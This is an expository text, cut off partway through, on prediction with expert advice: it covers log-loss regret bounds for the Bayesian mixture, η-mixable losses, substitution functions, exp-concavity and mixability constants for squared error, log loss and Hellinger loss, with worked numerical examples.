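# Mixable loss functions and how log-loss prediction bounds carry over to other losses

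## Prediction with expert advice under logarithmic loss

In prediction with expert advice, a forecaster predicts a sequence of outcomes one at a time, and before each prediction hears the predictions of several other forecasters, the "experts". The forecaster aims for a total score close to that of whichever expert turns out best. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, trace the subject to work by Blackwell, Hannan and others in the 1950s on repeated decision problems, and to later research on data compression, gambling and machine learning. The version with experts dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s.

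How close the forecaster can get depends on the scoring rule. Logarithmic loss has a very good guarantee that can be proved in a few lines. Koolen and van Erven (2010) showed in *Freezing and Sleeping* that guarantees of this kind carry over to a family of other scoring rules, the mixable losses, so it makes sense to start with the logarithmic case.

### The protocol

Number the experts $e = 1, \dots, N$ and the rounds $t = 1, \dots, T$. The forecaster who combines the advice goes by the name of the learner. Each round has four steps:

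1. Every expert $e$ announces a prediction $a_t^e$.
2. The learner, having seen all $N$ predictions, announces a prediction $a_t$.
3. The outcome $x_t$ appears.
4. Expert $e$ suffers the loss $\ell(a_t^e, x_t)$ and the learner suffers $\ell(a_t, x_t)$.

The loss function $\ell$ is fixed from the start and takes values in $[0, \infty]$. An expert can be any source of a prediction in each round, such as a meteorologist, a regression model, or the rule "same as yesterday". Experts may have private information and may learn over time, and they need not reveal how they make their predictions.

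A player's total loss is the sum of that player's losses over the $T$ rounds. The learner's regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best expert:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(a_t, x_t) \;-\; \min_{e} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(a_t^e, x_t).$$

The outcomes in this set-up can arise in any way. They may come from coin flips, a fixed formula, or an opponent who sees the learner's prediction and then picks the most damaging outcome. Vovk (1999), in *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies*, describes the learner as playing against everyone else, with the experts and "Reality" free to collude. A regret bound must therefore hold for every sequence of outcomes and every set of expert predictions, whereas classical statistics would treat the outcomes as draws from some random process and ask how well a method does on average.

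That generality is why the learner is measured against the experts. Cesa-Bianchi points out in his 2026 foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* that without a random source there is no expected loss to minimise. Against a hostile opponent, no forecaster can guarantee a small loss, so the best expert's loss serves as the baseline. If even the best expert predicts badly, a learner with small regret does too.

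### Logarithmic loss

For logarithmic loss, or log loss, a prediction is a probability distribution $p$ over the possible outcomes. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that $p$ gave to the outcome that occurred:

$$\ell(p, x) = -\ln p(x).$$

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has a loss of 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry. A forecaster who gives a 100% chance has zero loss if it rains and infinite loss if it stays dry.

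Wu and Szpankowski (2024), in *Online Learning under Logarithmic Loss*, motivate log loss with a problem in weather forecasting. The true chance of rain differs from day to day, and each day happens only once, so nobody can check a single 70% forecast against a frequency. They instead ask for a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. A loss with this property is called proper. Log loss is proper because, if the truth is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected loss equals the entropy of $p$, which the forecaster cannot influence, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$, which is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$. Other losses, such as squared error on probabilities, are also proper, so propriety alone does not single out log loss.

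Its special advantage for combining experts lies in how it adds up over rounds. Let $p_t^e(x_t)$ be the probability that expert $e$ gave to the outcome of round $t$, and multiply these numbers together:

$$P_e(x_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t^e(x_t), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln p_t^e(x_t) = -\ln P_e(x_{1:T}).$$

When each forecast is a probability for the next outcome given the earlier ones, the chain rule of probability makes $P_e(x_{1:T})$ the probability that expert $e$ assigns to the whole sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$. An expert's total log loss is therefore minus the logarithm of a single probability. The same goes for the learner, whose probability for the sequence can be written $P(x_{1:T})$, and the regret becomes

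$$R_T = \ln \frac{\max_e P_e(x_{1:T})}{P(x_{1:T})}.$$

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi interpret this ratio in two ways. The first involves a gambler who bets their whole fortune on each race in a series, dividing it among the horses in proportion to the forecast probabilities. Each race multiplies the fortune by the winner's odds times the share bet on the winner. The odds are the same for everyone, so they cancel when comparing two gamblers, and the ratio is the best expert's final fortune divided by the learner's. The second interpretation comes from data compression. A distribution $P$ gives a code that uses about $-\log_2 P(x_{1:T})$ bits to encode the sequence, and the regret divided by $\ln 2$ is the number of extra bits the learner's code needs compared with the best expert's.

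### The Bayesian mixture and its bound

In the gambling interpretation, the Bayesian mixture corresponds to splitting the starting capital equally among the $N$ experts and letting each bet its share. The combined final fortune is always at least that of the most successful expert, which is $1/N$ of what that expert would have ended with if it had started with all the capital.

The learner first chooses prior weights $w(1), \dots, w(N)$, which are non-negative and sum to one. In round $t$ the mixing weight of expert $e$ is

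$$w_t(e) = \frac{w(e)\, P_e(x_{1:t-1})}{\sum_{j} w(j)\, P_j(x_{1:t-1})},$$

with $P_e = 1$ before the first round, and the learner predicts with the weighted average of the experts' distributions:

$$p_t(x) = \sum_{e} w_t(e)\, p_t^e(x).$$

To run the rule, the learner keeps one weight per expert. After each outcome $x_t$, it multiplies the weight of each expert $e$ by $p_t^e(x_t)$, the probability that expert gave to the outcome, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Under log loss, $p_t^e(x_t)$ equals $\exp(-\text{loss})$, so each weight shrinks exponentially in the expert's latest loss. Vovk's aggregating algorithm keeps this update for other losses.

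The formula for $w_t(e)$ is Bayes' rule with experts in place of hypotheses. The learner need not believe that one of the experts is right about how the data arise, because the bound that follows is derived by arithmetic alone. Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, note that predictors of the weather or the stock market can seldom count as "true", and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi avoid the word "prior" for the starting weights because their setting is not Bayesian.

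**Theorem.** For every sequence of outcomes, every set of expert predictions and every expert $e$, the total log loss of the Bayesian mixture is at most the total log loss of expert $e$ plus $\ln(1/w(e))$. With equal weights $w(e) = 1/N$, the regret is at most $\ln N$.

*Proof.* Let $W_t = \sum_e w(e)\, P_e(x_{1:t})$, so that $W_0 = 1$. The probability that the mixture gives to the outcome of round $t$ is

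$$p_t(x_t) = \frac{\sum_e w(e)\, P_e(x_{1:t-1})\, p_t^e(x_t)}{W_{t-1}} = \frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}.$$

Multiply these fractions over all rounds. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves

$$P(x_{1:T}) = \frac{W_T}{W_0} = \sum_{e} w(e)\, P_e(x_{1:T}).$$

The mixture's probability of the whole sequence is thus a sum of non-negative terms, and a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. For each expert $e$,

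$$P(x_{1:T}) \ge w(e)\, P_e(x_{1:T}).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\ln P(x_{1:T}) \le -\ln P_e(x_{1:T}) + \ln \frac{1}{w(e)}.$$

Putting $w(e) = 1/N$ and choosing the best expert for $e$ gives $R_T \le \ln N$. One case needs a separate word. If some $W_t$ is zero, the mixing weights are undefined from then on, but every expert with positive weight has by then suffered an infinite loss, so the inequality holds whatever the learner does next. ∎

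The proof uses only the probabilities that each expert assigned to the outcomes that occurred, so the learner never has to know what an expert would have predicted if earlier outcomes had been different.

Suppose expert A forecasts rain with probability 0.8 every day, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.2. They start with equal weights, and over four days it rains every day except the third.

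| Day | Outcome | Weights of A, B, C | Mixture's chance of rain | Probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | rain | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | dry | 0.69, 0.27, 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 4 | rain | 0.45, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The product of the last column is 0.057, which gives a total log loss of 2.86. Expert A, the best of the three, gave the sequence a probability of $0.8^3 \times 0.2 = 0.102$, for a total log loss of 2.28. The regret is therefore 0.58, below the theorem's bound of $\ln 3 = 1.10$. If it kept raining three days in four, A's share of the weight would approach one and the regret would rise towards 1.10 without exceeding it.

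### How good the bound is

The regret bound $\ln N$ does not depend on the number of rounds, $T$. With a thousand experts, the learner's total log loss exceeds the best expert's by at most about 6.9, however many rounds there are. With a million experts, the limit is about 13.8. Wu and Szpankowski cite a general regret bound for bounded convex losses that grows like $\sqrt{T \ln N}$. Log loss permits smaller regret than this, even though it is unbounded and the general bound does not apply to it.

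No method can guarantee, for every set of $N$ experts, that the learner's loss exceeds the best expert's by less than $\ln N$. Suppose the outcomes are bits, $N = 2^k$, and each expert predicts a different string of $k$ bits with certainty. The learner's probabilities for the $N$ strings sum to one, so at least one string gets probability $1/N$ or less. If that string occurs, the expert who predicted it has zero loss and the learner has a loss of at least $\ln N$.

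For a particular set of experts, it may be possible to improve on the mixture. If the learner can work out what every expert would predict after every possible past, it can use the forecaster that gives each sequence a probability proportional to $\max_e P_e(x_{1:T})$. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that this forecaster has the smallest possible worst-case regret and the same regret on every sequence. With the three rain forecasters and four days, that regret is 0.70, whereas the mixture's worst case, four days of rain, is 0.95. However, the optimal forecaster requires $T$ in advance, and computing its predictions means summing over exponentially many sequences, while the mixture doesn't require $T$ and uses only one multiplication per expert per round.

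A weighted average of the numbers $P_e(x_{1:T})$ cannot exceed the largest of them, so the mixture never beats the best expert. Koolen and de Rooij consider this a drawback, because an expert who predicts well in one stretch of the data and poorly in the rest contributes almost nothing. They put prior weights on sequences of experts instead of single experts, so that the learner can benefit from switching between them.

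Unequal weights let the theorem cover an infinite list of experts, because the proof works unchanged for a countable sum. The term $\ln(1/w(e))$ bounds the learner's excess loss over expert $e$, and it is smaller for experts given more initial weight. The idea goes back to De Santis, Markowsky and Wegman (1988), who showed in *Learning Probabilistic Prediction Functions* how to predict as well as the best of a countable collection of prediction functions by trading off a function's simplicity against its accuracy. Vovk, in *Competitive On-line Linear Regression*, credits them with the analysis of Bayesian merging for the log-loss game.

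The last step of the proof fails for a continuum of experts because each expert has weight zero, but the mixture can still be defined as an integral. Suppose there is one expert for each $q$ between 0 and 1, who gives the outcome 1 probability $q$ in every round. With uniform weights, the mixture predicts a 1 with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ ones among $n$ outcomes, which is Laplace's rule of succession. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that its regret against the best fixed $q$ is at most $\ln(T+1)$ after $T$ rounds, with equality when all the outcomes are the same. The bound now grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

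### Forecasts that are not probabilities

All of this works because, under log loss, $\exp(-\text{loss})$ is a probability, and a weighted average of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution, which the learner can announce. Many forecasts lack this structure. For example, a weather service may predict that tomorrow's high will be 14 degrees, a forecast usually scored by the squared error $(a - x)^2$. Here $\exp(-(a - x)^2)$ is not a probability that the forecaster announced, and averaging such exponentials over the experts does not, in general, give the corresponding exponential for any single forecast.

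A learner can always use methods that ignore the experts' predictions and look only at their past losses. The standard method of this type is Hedge. Koolen, in *Machine Learning Theory. Lecture 12*, shows its regret for bounded losses growing like $\sqrt{T}$, and then asks when the learner can do better. Under log loss, the learner can achieve a regret of $\ln N$, which does not grow with time. How much of this guarantee carries over when the forecasts are single numbers scored by squared error?

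## What it means for a loss function to be η-mixable

The log-loss proof bounds the learner's loss from above, so the learner can get a similar guarantee under squared error from a forecast whose $\exp(-\text{loss})$ is at least the weighted average of $\exp(-\text{loss})$ for every outcome, even if it doesn't match that average exactly. A loss function is mixable if such a forecast always exists.

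### The definition

Let $\eta$ be a positive number. A loss function $\ell$ is $\eta$-mixable if

- for all expert predictions $a^1, \dots, a^N$ and all mixing weights $p(1), \dots, p(N)$,
- there is a single prediction $a$ such that,
- for every outcome $x$,

$$\ell(a, x) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \sum_{e} p(e)\, \exp\!\big(-\eta\, \ell(a^e, x)\big).$$

A loss is mixable if it is $\eta$-mixable for some $\eta > 0$. This is the definition that Koolen and van Erven use.

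The right-hand side is the mix loss, a kind of average of the experts' losses found by applying $\exp(-\eta\,\cdot)$ to each loss, taking the weighted average, and inverting the exponential. It lies between the smallest loss and the ordinary weighted average, and moves toward the smallest as $\eta$ grows. If two equally weighted experts have losses 0 and 1, the mix loss is 0.44 for $\eta = 1/2$, 0.38 for $\eta = 1$, 0.28 for $\eta = 2$ and 0.07 for $\eta = 10$. A larger $\eta$ therefore makes the condition harder for the learner to meet.

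Meeting a harder target gives a better guarantee. As in the log-loss proof, keeping only expert $e$'s term of the sum shows that the mix loss is at most $\ell(a^e, x) + \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{p(e)}$. Over many rounds, with suitably updated weights, the regret is therefore at most $(\ln N)/\eta$.

### Choosing the prediction before the outcome

The order of the three conditions matters because the learner announces $a$ before seeing $x$. If $a$ could depend on $x$, the learner could copy the expert with the smallest loss on $x$. The mix loss is never below that expert's loss, so the inequality would always hold, and every loss would be $\eta$-mixable for every $\eta$.

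Orabona first states the definition for a single function of the prediction, then warns of this trap. In online learning that function is unknown until the outcome appears, so a single choice of $a$ has to work for a whole class of functions, with one function per outcome. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025) also defines mixability one function at a time, but its algorithm adds the missing requirement that the learner satisfy the inequality without access to the current loss.

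A substitution function is a rule that turns the weights and the experts' predictions into a suitable $a$. Vovk describes it as the second of two steps. The learner first computes the mix loss for every possible outcome. This list of losses is called a pseudoprediction because there may be no allowed prediction with exactly those losses. The substitution function then replaces the list with an allowed prediction whose loss is at most the mix loss for every outcome.

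Consider squared error with outcomes 0 and 1 and $\eta = 2$. One expert predicts 0 and has weight 0.9, and another predicts 1 and has weight 0.1.

| | Loss if $x = 0$ | Loss if $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mix loss | 0.045 | 0.753 |
| Predict 0.100, the weighted average | 0.010 | 0.810 |
| Predict 0.146 | 0.021 | 0.729 |
| Predict 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.563 |

The learner can predict any value between 0.133 and 0.212, because all of them satisfy both inequalities. The weighted average is too low, since its loss exceeds the mix loss if the outcome is 1, and 0.250 is too high, since its loss exceeds the mix loss if the outcome is 0.

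Vovk recommends the prediction for which the largest excess over the pseudoprediction, across all outcomes, is as small as possible. Write $m(0)$ and $m(1)$ for the two mix losses. Raising $a$ increases the loss $a^2$ and decreases the loss $(1-a)^2$, so the best compromise makes $a^2 - m(0)$ equal to $(1-a)^2 - m(1)$. Solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m(0) - m(1)}{2},$$

which is the 0.146 in the table. Koolen gives the equivalent formula for the interval from −1 to 1, where it works even if the outcome can fall anywhere in the interval. Only the difference between the two mix losses enters the formula. Multiplying all the weights by the same number shifts both mix losses equally and leaves $a$ unchanged, so the learner never has to rescale the weights to sum to one. Vovk counts this as a crucial advantage, since rescaling can be expensive when there are infinitely many experts.

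### Log loss meets the condition exactly

For log loss with $\eta = 1$, each exponential is the probability $p^e(x)$ that expert $e$ gave to the outcome, and the mix loss is

$$-\ln \sum_e p(e)\, p^e(x),$$

which is the log loss of the ordinary mixture of the experts' distributions. Log loss is therefore 1-mixable, with the mixture as the substitution function and with equality for every outcome. The learner has no freedom here. Any other distribution gives some outcome a lower probability than the mixture does, and so has a loss above the mix loss if that outcome occurs.

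Log loss is not $\eta$-mixable for any $\eta > 1$. The learner would need a distribution $q$ with $q(x)^\eta \ge \sum_e p(e)\, p^e(x)^\eta$ for every $x$. Since $z \mapsto z^\eta$ is strictly convex for $\eta > 1$, the right-hand side is at least the mixture's probability of $x$ raised to the power $\eta$, and strictly larger if experts with positive weight disagree on $x$. So if such experts disagree on any outcome, $q$ would have to be at least as large as the mixture on every outcome and larger on some, and its probabilities would sum to more than one.

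### The geometric definition

Mixability depends only on which lists of losses the learner can achieve, so it can be defined geometrically instead of by the inequality. *Mixability is Bayes Risk Curvature Relative to Log Loss* (van Erven, Reid and Williamson, 2012) starts from the geometric definition. With $n$ possible outcomes, each prediction gives a point in $n$-dimensional space whose coordinates are its losses under the different outcomes. The superprediction set contains these points and every point that is at least as large as one of them in every coordinate. The loss is $\eta$-mixable exactly when replacing each coordinate $\lambda$ by $\exp(-\eta\lambda)$ turns this set into a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points.

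The two definitions agree. Exponentiating turns the pseudoprediction into the weighted average of the experts' points and reverses the order, so lower losses become larger coordinates. If the exponentiated set is convex, it contains this average, so some prediction matches or beats the pseudoprediction. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds and take any two points of the exponentiated set. Each is at or below some prediction's point in every coordinate, so a weighted average of the two is at or below the same weighted average of those predictions' points. By the inequality, that second average is at or below the point of a single prediction. The set contains everything below its members, down to zero, so it contains the weighted average of the original two points and is convex.

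Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues, in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, express the same fact by saying that any mixture of superpredictions is itself a superprediction. Koolen notes that the original inequality only needs to be checked for pairs of experts, because convexity is a condition on pairs of points.

With two outcomes the set lies in the plane. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2018) gives the definition in this form. Under log loss, a forecaster who gives outcome 1 probability $q$ has losses $-\ln(1-q)$ and $-\ln q$. With $\eta = 1$ the exponentiated point is $(1-q,\, q)$, which traces the straight line from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ as $q$ varies. The set is the triangle below this line, which is convex. The set stays convex for $\eta < 1$, where the line bulges outwards, but not for $\eta > 1$, where it bends inwards.

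Under squared error, the prediction $a$ gives the point

$$(u, v) = \big(e^{-\eta a^2},\; e^{-\eta (1-a)^2}\big).$$

As $a$ rises from 0 to 1, the point moves up and to the left from $(1, e^{-\eta})$ to $(e^{-\eta}, 1)$. The slope of the curve is

$$\frac{dv}{du} = -\frac{1-a}{a}\, e^{\eta(2a-1)}.$$

The set below the curve is convex if and only if the curve never gets steeper as $a$ increases. The logarithm of the steepness has derivative $2\eta - \frac{1}{a(1-a)}$ with respect to $a$, so we need $\eta \le \frac{1}{2a(1-a)}$ for every $a$ between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is smallest at $a = 1/2$, where it equals 2. Squared error with outcomes 0 and 1 is therefore $\eta$-mixable exactly when $\eta \le 2$.

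The condition fails for $\eta = 3$. The midpoint between the points for $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ has both coordinates equal to 0.525, but the prediction $1/2$ reaches only 0.472 in each. Any other prediction raises one coordinate and lowers the other, so no prediction reaches 0.525 in both.

The same picture can be drawn without exponentiating the losses. A straight line $c_0 u + c_1 v = 1$ with positive coefficients becomes the curve $c_0 e^{-\lambda_0} + c_1 e^{-\lambda_1} = 1$, where $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ are $\eta$ times the losses. This curve is the boundary of log loss's superprediction set, shifted by $(\ln c_0, \ln c_1)$. A convex set has a line touching it at each boundary point, with the whole set on one side. So the superprediction set of $\eta\ell$ must, for each of its boundary points, fit inside a shifted copy of log loss's set that touches it at that point. Cabrera Pacheco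 and Williamson (2023), in *The Geometry of Mixability*, prove that this condition characterises $\eta$-mixability for sufficiently smooth proper losses with any finite number of outcomes. They describe the smaller set as sliding freely inside the larger one.

### Smaller values of η, and other units

**Proposition.** If a loss is $\eta$-mixable, it is $\eta'$-mixable for every $\eta'$ with $0 < \eta' < \eta$.

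*Proof.* Fix the experts' predictions, the weights and an outcome $x$, and let $z_e = \exp(-\eta'\, \ell(a^e, x))$. The power $r = \eta/\eta'$ is greater than 1, so $z \mapsto z^r$ is convex and Jensen's inequality gives

$$\Big(\sum_e p(e)\, z_e\Big)^{r} \;\le\; \sum_e p(e)\, z_e^{\,r} = \sum_e p(e)\, \exp\!\big(-\eta\, \ell(a^e, x)\big).$$

Take logarithms and divide by $-\eta$, which reverses the inequality:

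$$-\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \sum_e p(e)\, e^{-\eta\, \ell(a^e, x)} \;\le\; -\frac{1}{\eta'} \ln \sum_e p(e)\, e^{-\eta'\, \ell(a^e, x)}.$$

The mix loss for $\eta$ is thus never above the mix loss for $\eta'$. A prediction that does at least as well as the mix loss for $\eta$, whatever the outcome, also does so for $\eta'$. ∎

Orabona traces this argument to Vovk's 1998 work. The argument means that a single number, the mixability constant, describes how mixable a loss is. This constant is the largest $\eta$ for which the loss is $\eta$-mixable, so it gives the smallest bound $(\ln N)/\eta$.

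The constant $\eta$ depends on the units of the loss. If we multiply a loss $\ell$ by $c > 0$, the new loss is $(\eta/c)$-mixable exactly when $\ell$ is $\eta$-mixable, because $\frac{\eta}{c} \times c\,\ell = \eta\,\ell$ and the exponentials in the definition do not change. The regret bound becomes $c$ times as large. For example, log loss in bits is the natural-logarithm version divided by $\ln 2$. Its mixability constant is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and its regret bound is $\log_2 N$ bits.

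The same rule applies to temperature forecasts. If all forecasts and outcomes lie within a range of 40 degrees, rescaling that range to $[0,1]$ divides squared errors by $40^2 = 1600$, so the mixability constant in the original units is $2/1600$. With ten forecasters, the learner can keep its total squared error within $800 \ln 10$, or about 1,840 squared degrees, of the best forecaster's over any number of days. For comparison, the largest possible squared error on a single day is 1,600 squared degrees.

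### Convexity and proper losses

Neither mixability nor convexity of the loss in the prediction implies the other. Absolute loss, $|a - x|$, is convex in $a$, but Orabona proves that it is not mixable for any $\eta$. The loss $(b^2 - x)^2$, where the learner predicts a number $b$ between 0 and 1, is mixable but not convex. It is 2-mixable because the learner can achieve the same lists of losses as under squared error, which is 2-mixable. It is not convex because, when $x = 1$, its second derivative in $b$ is $12b^2 - 4$, which is negative for $b$ below about 0.58.

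A mixable loss must have a convex superprediction set. The mix loss is never above the weighted average of the experts' losses, so some prediction does at least as well as that average for every outcome. If the superprediction set is not convex, then the loss is not mixable, a quick test that van Erven and his co-authors credit to Kalnishkan and Vyugin.

The test also shows that a proper loss need not be mixable. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain and loses one point whenever the outcome they rated more likely does not occur. Reporting the true probability minimises the expected loss, so this loss is proper. But every forecast gives the two outcomes losses of either $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$, and no forecast matches the average of these pairs, $(1/2, 1/2)$. The superprediction set is therefore not convex, so the loss is not mixable.

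A loss can also be mixable without being proper. Cabrera Pacheco and Williamson take log loss for two outcomes and swap the probabilities, so that the forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that did not occur. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% does best to report 30%, so the loss is not proper. It is still 1-mixable because the swap does not change the lists of achievable losses.

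Swapping the labels back makes the loss proper again, and a similar relabelling works for many other losses. The new label for each prediction is a probability distribution under which that prediction has the lowest expected loss. Van Erven and colleagues explain that the relabelled loss is proper and, under fairly general conditions, has the same mixability constant. Chernov and Vovk use such a relabelling for two outcomes, which lets them assume without loss of generality that a mixable loss is proper.

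### Exp-concavity and the price of plain averaging

The simplest way to combine numerical forecasts is to take their weighted average. Kivinen and Warmuth analysed the method that results from keeping the weights of Vovk's aggregating algorithm and predicting with this average. The corresponding condition on the loss is exp-concavity. A loss is $\eta$-exp-concave if, for every outcome $x$, the function $a \mapsto \exp(-\eta\,\ell(a, x))$ is concave. Jensen's inequality then gives

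$$\exp\!\Big(-\eta\, \ell\Big(\sum_e p(e)\, a^e,\; x\Big)\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_e p(e)\, \exp\!\big(-\eta\, \ell(a^e, x)\big).$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $-\eta$ turns this into the mixability inequality, with the weighted average as the prediction $a$. Every $\eta$-exp-concave loss on a convex set of predictions is therefore $\eta$-mixable. The converse fails because mixability allows any substitution function.

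Exp-concavity also depends on how forecasters express their predictions, whereas mixability does not. Suppose forecasters state log-odds $z$ instead of probabilities $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, but are still scored by the log loss of $q$. This is the logistic loss, and it is 1-mixable because it has the same achievable losses as log loss. The substitution function converts the log-odds to probabilities, averages them and converts the result back. If the log-odds are averaged directly, the regret bound depends on the exp-concavity constant, which Zhang and colleagues give as only $e^{-D}$ when $z$ lies between $-D$ and $D$. For $D = 5$, which allows probabilities from 0.7% to 99.3%, that bound is about $148 \ln N$, compared with $\ln N$ for averaging probabilities.

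For squared error on $[0,1]$, the exp-concavity constant follows from differentiating twice:

$$\frac{d^2}{da^2}\, e^{-\eta (a-x)^2} = \big(4\eta^2 (a-x)^2 - 2\eta\big)\, e^{-\eta (a-x)^2}.$$

The second derivative of $e^{-\eta(a-x)^2}$ with respect to the prediction is never positive if and only if $(a-x)^2 \le \frac{1}{2\eta}$ for all predictions and outcomes. The largest value of $(a-x)^2$ is 1, when the prediction is at one end of the interval and the outcome is at the other. Squared error is therefore $\eta$-exp-concave only for $\eta \le 1/2$, although it is $\eta$-mixable for $\eta$ up to 2.

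Plain averaging guarantees regret of at most $2 \ln N$, four times the $\frac{1}{2} \ln N$ guaranteed by a better substitution function. For the ten temperature forecasters, this raises the bound from about 1,840 squared degrees to about 7,370. These are worst-case guarantees, and plain averaging may do just as well on a particular sequence. Plain averaging is also simpler, but it saves little computation under squared error, because the formula $a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(m(0) - m(1))$ requires only two sums over the experts instead of one.

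## Which losses are mixable, and with what constant

The curve that gave $\eta = 2$ for squared error works for any smooth loss with two outcomes. Let $L_0(a)$ and $L_1(a)$ be the losses of prediction $a$ under outcomes 0 and 1. As before, the loss is $\eta$-mixable exactly when the curve of exponentiated points $(e^{-\eta L_0(a)}, e^{-\eta L_1(a)})$ never gets steeper as $a$ rises from 0 to 1. Its steepness is $-\frac{L_1'}{L_0'}\, e^{\eta(L_0 - L_1)}$. Taking the logarithm and differentiating turns the condition into

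$$\eta\,(L_0' - L_1') \;\le\; \frac{L_0''}{L_0'} - \frac{L_1''}{L_1'} \qquad \text{for every } a.$$

Multiply both sides by $-L_0' L_1'$, which is positive because $L_0$ rises and $L_1$ falls. The condition becomes $1/\eta \ge c$, where

$$c \;=\; \sup_{0<a<1} \frac{L_0'(a)\, L_1'(a)^2 - L_1'(a)\, L_0'(a)^2}{L_0'(a)\, L_1''(a) - L_1'(a)\, L_0''(a)}.$$

The mixability constant is therefore $\eta = 1/c$. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1994), in *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice*, gave this formula as a simpler way to obtain a constant that Vovk's earlier analysis already implied. They also proved that no learner can guarantee a smaller multiple of $\ln N$ when there are many experts and rounds.

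### Conditions and three examples

The formula requires that

- a perfect forecast costs nothing, so $L_0(0) = L_1(1) = 0$;
- both functions are twice differentiable between 0 and 1, with $L_0' > 0$ and $L_1' < 0$;
- the denominator is positive for every $a$ between 0 and 1;
- $c$ is finite.

For squared error, $L_0' = 2a$, $L_1' = -2(1-a)$ and both second derivatives equal 2, so the numerator is $8a(1-a)$ and the denominator is 4. The table also includes log loss and Hellinger loss, which compares the square roots of probabilities.

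| Loss | $L_0(a)$ | $L_1(a)$ | Ratio | $c$ | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | $-\ln(1-a)$ | $-\ln a$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| Squared error | $a^2$ | $(1-a)^2$ | $2a(1-a)$ | $1/2$ | $2$ |
| Hellinger loss | $1-\sqrt{1-a}$ | $1-\sqrt{a}$ | $\sqrt{a(1-a)}\,\big(\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{1-a}\big)$ | $1/\sqrt{2}$ | $\sqrt{2}$ |

Both factors of the Hellinger ratio peak at $a = 1/2$, which gives $c = 1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$.

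A positive denominator ensures that, for each probability of outcome 1, a single prediction minimises the expected loss. Absolute loss doesn't meet this condition because its second derivatives are zero, which makes the denominator zero. Even with a positive denominator, $c$ can be infinite. Haussler and colleagues give the example $L_0(a) = (1-a)^{-\alpha} - 1$ and $L_1(a) = a^{-\alpha} - 1$ with $\alpha > 0$. The ratio grows without limit as $a$ approaches 0 or 1, so this loss is not mixable for any $\eta$. With $\alpha = 1$, a forecaster who gave 1% to the event that happened loses 99 points, compared with 4.6 under log loss.

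The ratio at a point $a$ matters for experts whose predictions lie near $a$. Under squared error, the difficult region is around $1/2$. If no expert ever gives more than a 10% chance, as might happen with forecasts of rare floods, only the part of the curve up to $a = 0.1$ matters. The learner can then use $\eta = 1/(2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9) \approx 5.6$, which lowers the regret bound from $0.5 \ln N$ to $0.18 \ln N$. Haussler and colleagues report a smaller gain, with $\eta$ rising to about 2.4, when experts may predict only 0 or 1 but the learner may predict anything in between.

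### The substitution function for squared error

The constant guarantees that a suitable prediction exists, but the learner still has to find one. For squared error with outcomes 0 and 1, the two mix losses $m(0)$ and $m(1)$ allow any prediction in the range

$$1 - \sqrt{m(1)} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \sqrt{m(0)}.$$

The formula from the previous section, $a = \frac12 + \frac12\big(m(0) - m(1)\big)$, makes the two differences $a^2 - m(0)$ and $(1-a)^2 - m(1)$ equal. Suppose their common value were positive. Both losses would then be too high, and any other prediction would raise one of them further, so no prediction could meet both conditions. Mixability rules this out, so the formula always lands in the allowed range when $\eta \le 2$. Written out for $\eta = 2$, it is

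$$a \;=\; \frac12 - \frac14 \ln \frac{\sum_e p(e)\, e^{-2 (a^e)^2}}{\sum_e p(e)\, e^{-2(1-a^e)^2}}.$$

The result is always between 0 and 1 because each expert's losses under the two outcomes differ by at most 1, so the mix losses do too.

A rule that uses only the experts' weighted average cannot replace this formula. Haussler and colleagues compare two pairs of experts with the same weighted average, $1/2$. In the first pair, the experts predict 0 and 0.7 with weights $2/7$ and $5/7$, and the learner must predict at least 0.52. In the second, they predict 0.3 and 1 with weights $5/7$ and $2/7$, and the learner must predict at most 0.48. A rule based only on the average would give the same prediction for both pairs, which cannot satisfy both bounds.

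### Curvature relative to log loss

For proper losses, van Erven and colleagues found a simpler expression with a clear meaning. Suppose outcome 1 has probability $q$ and the forecaster knows it. The lowest expected loss the forecaster can achieve is known as the Bayes risk, $\underline{L}(q)$. For a proper loss the forecaster achieves it by reporting $q$, so

$$\underline{L}(q) = (1-q)\, L_0(q) + q\, L_1(q), \qquad (1-q)\, L_0'(q) + q\, L_1'(q) = 0.$$

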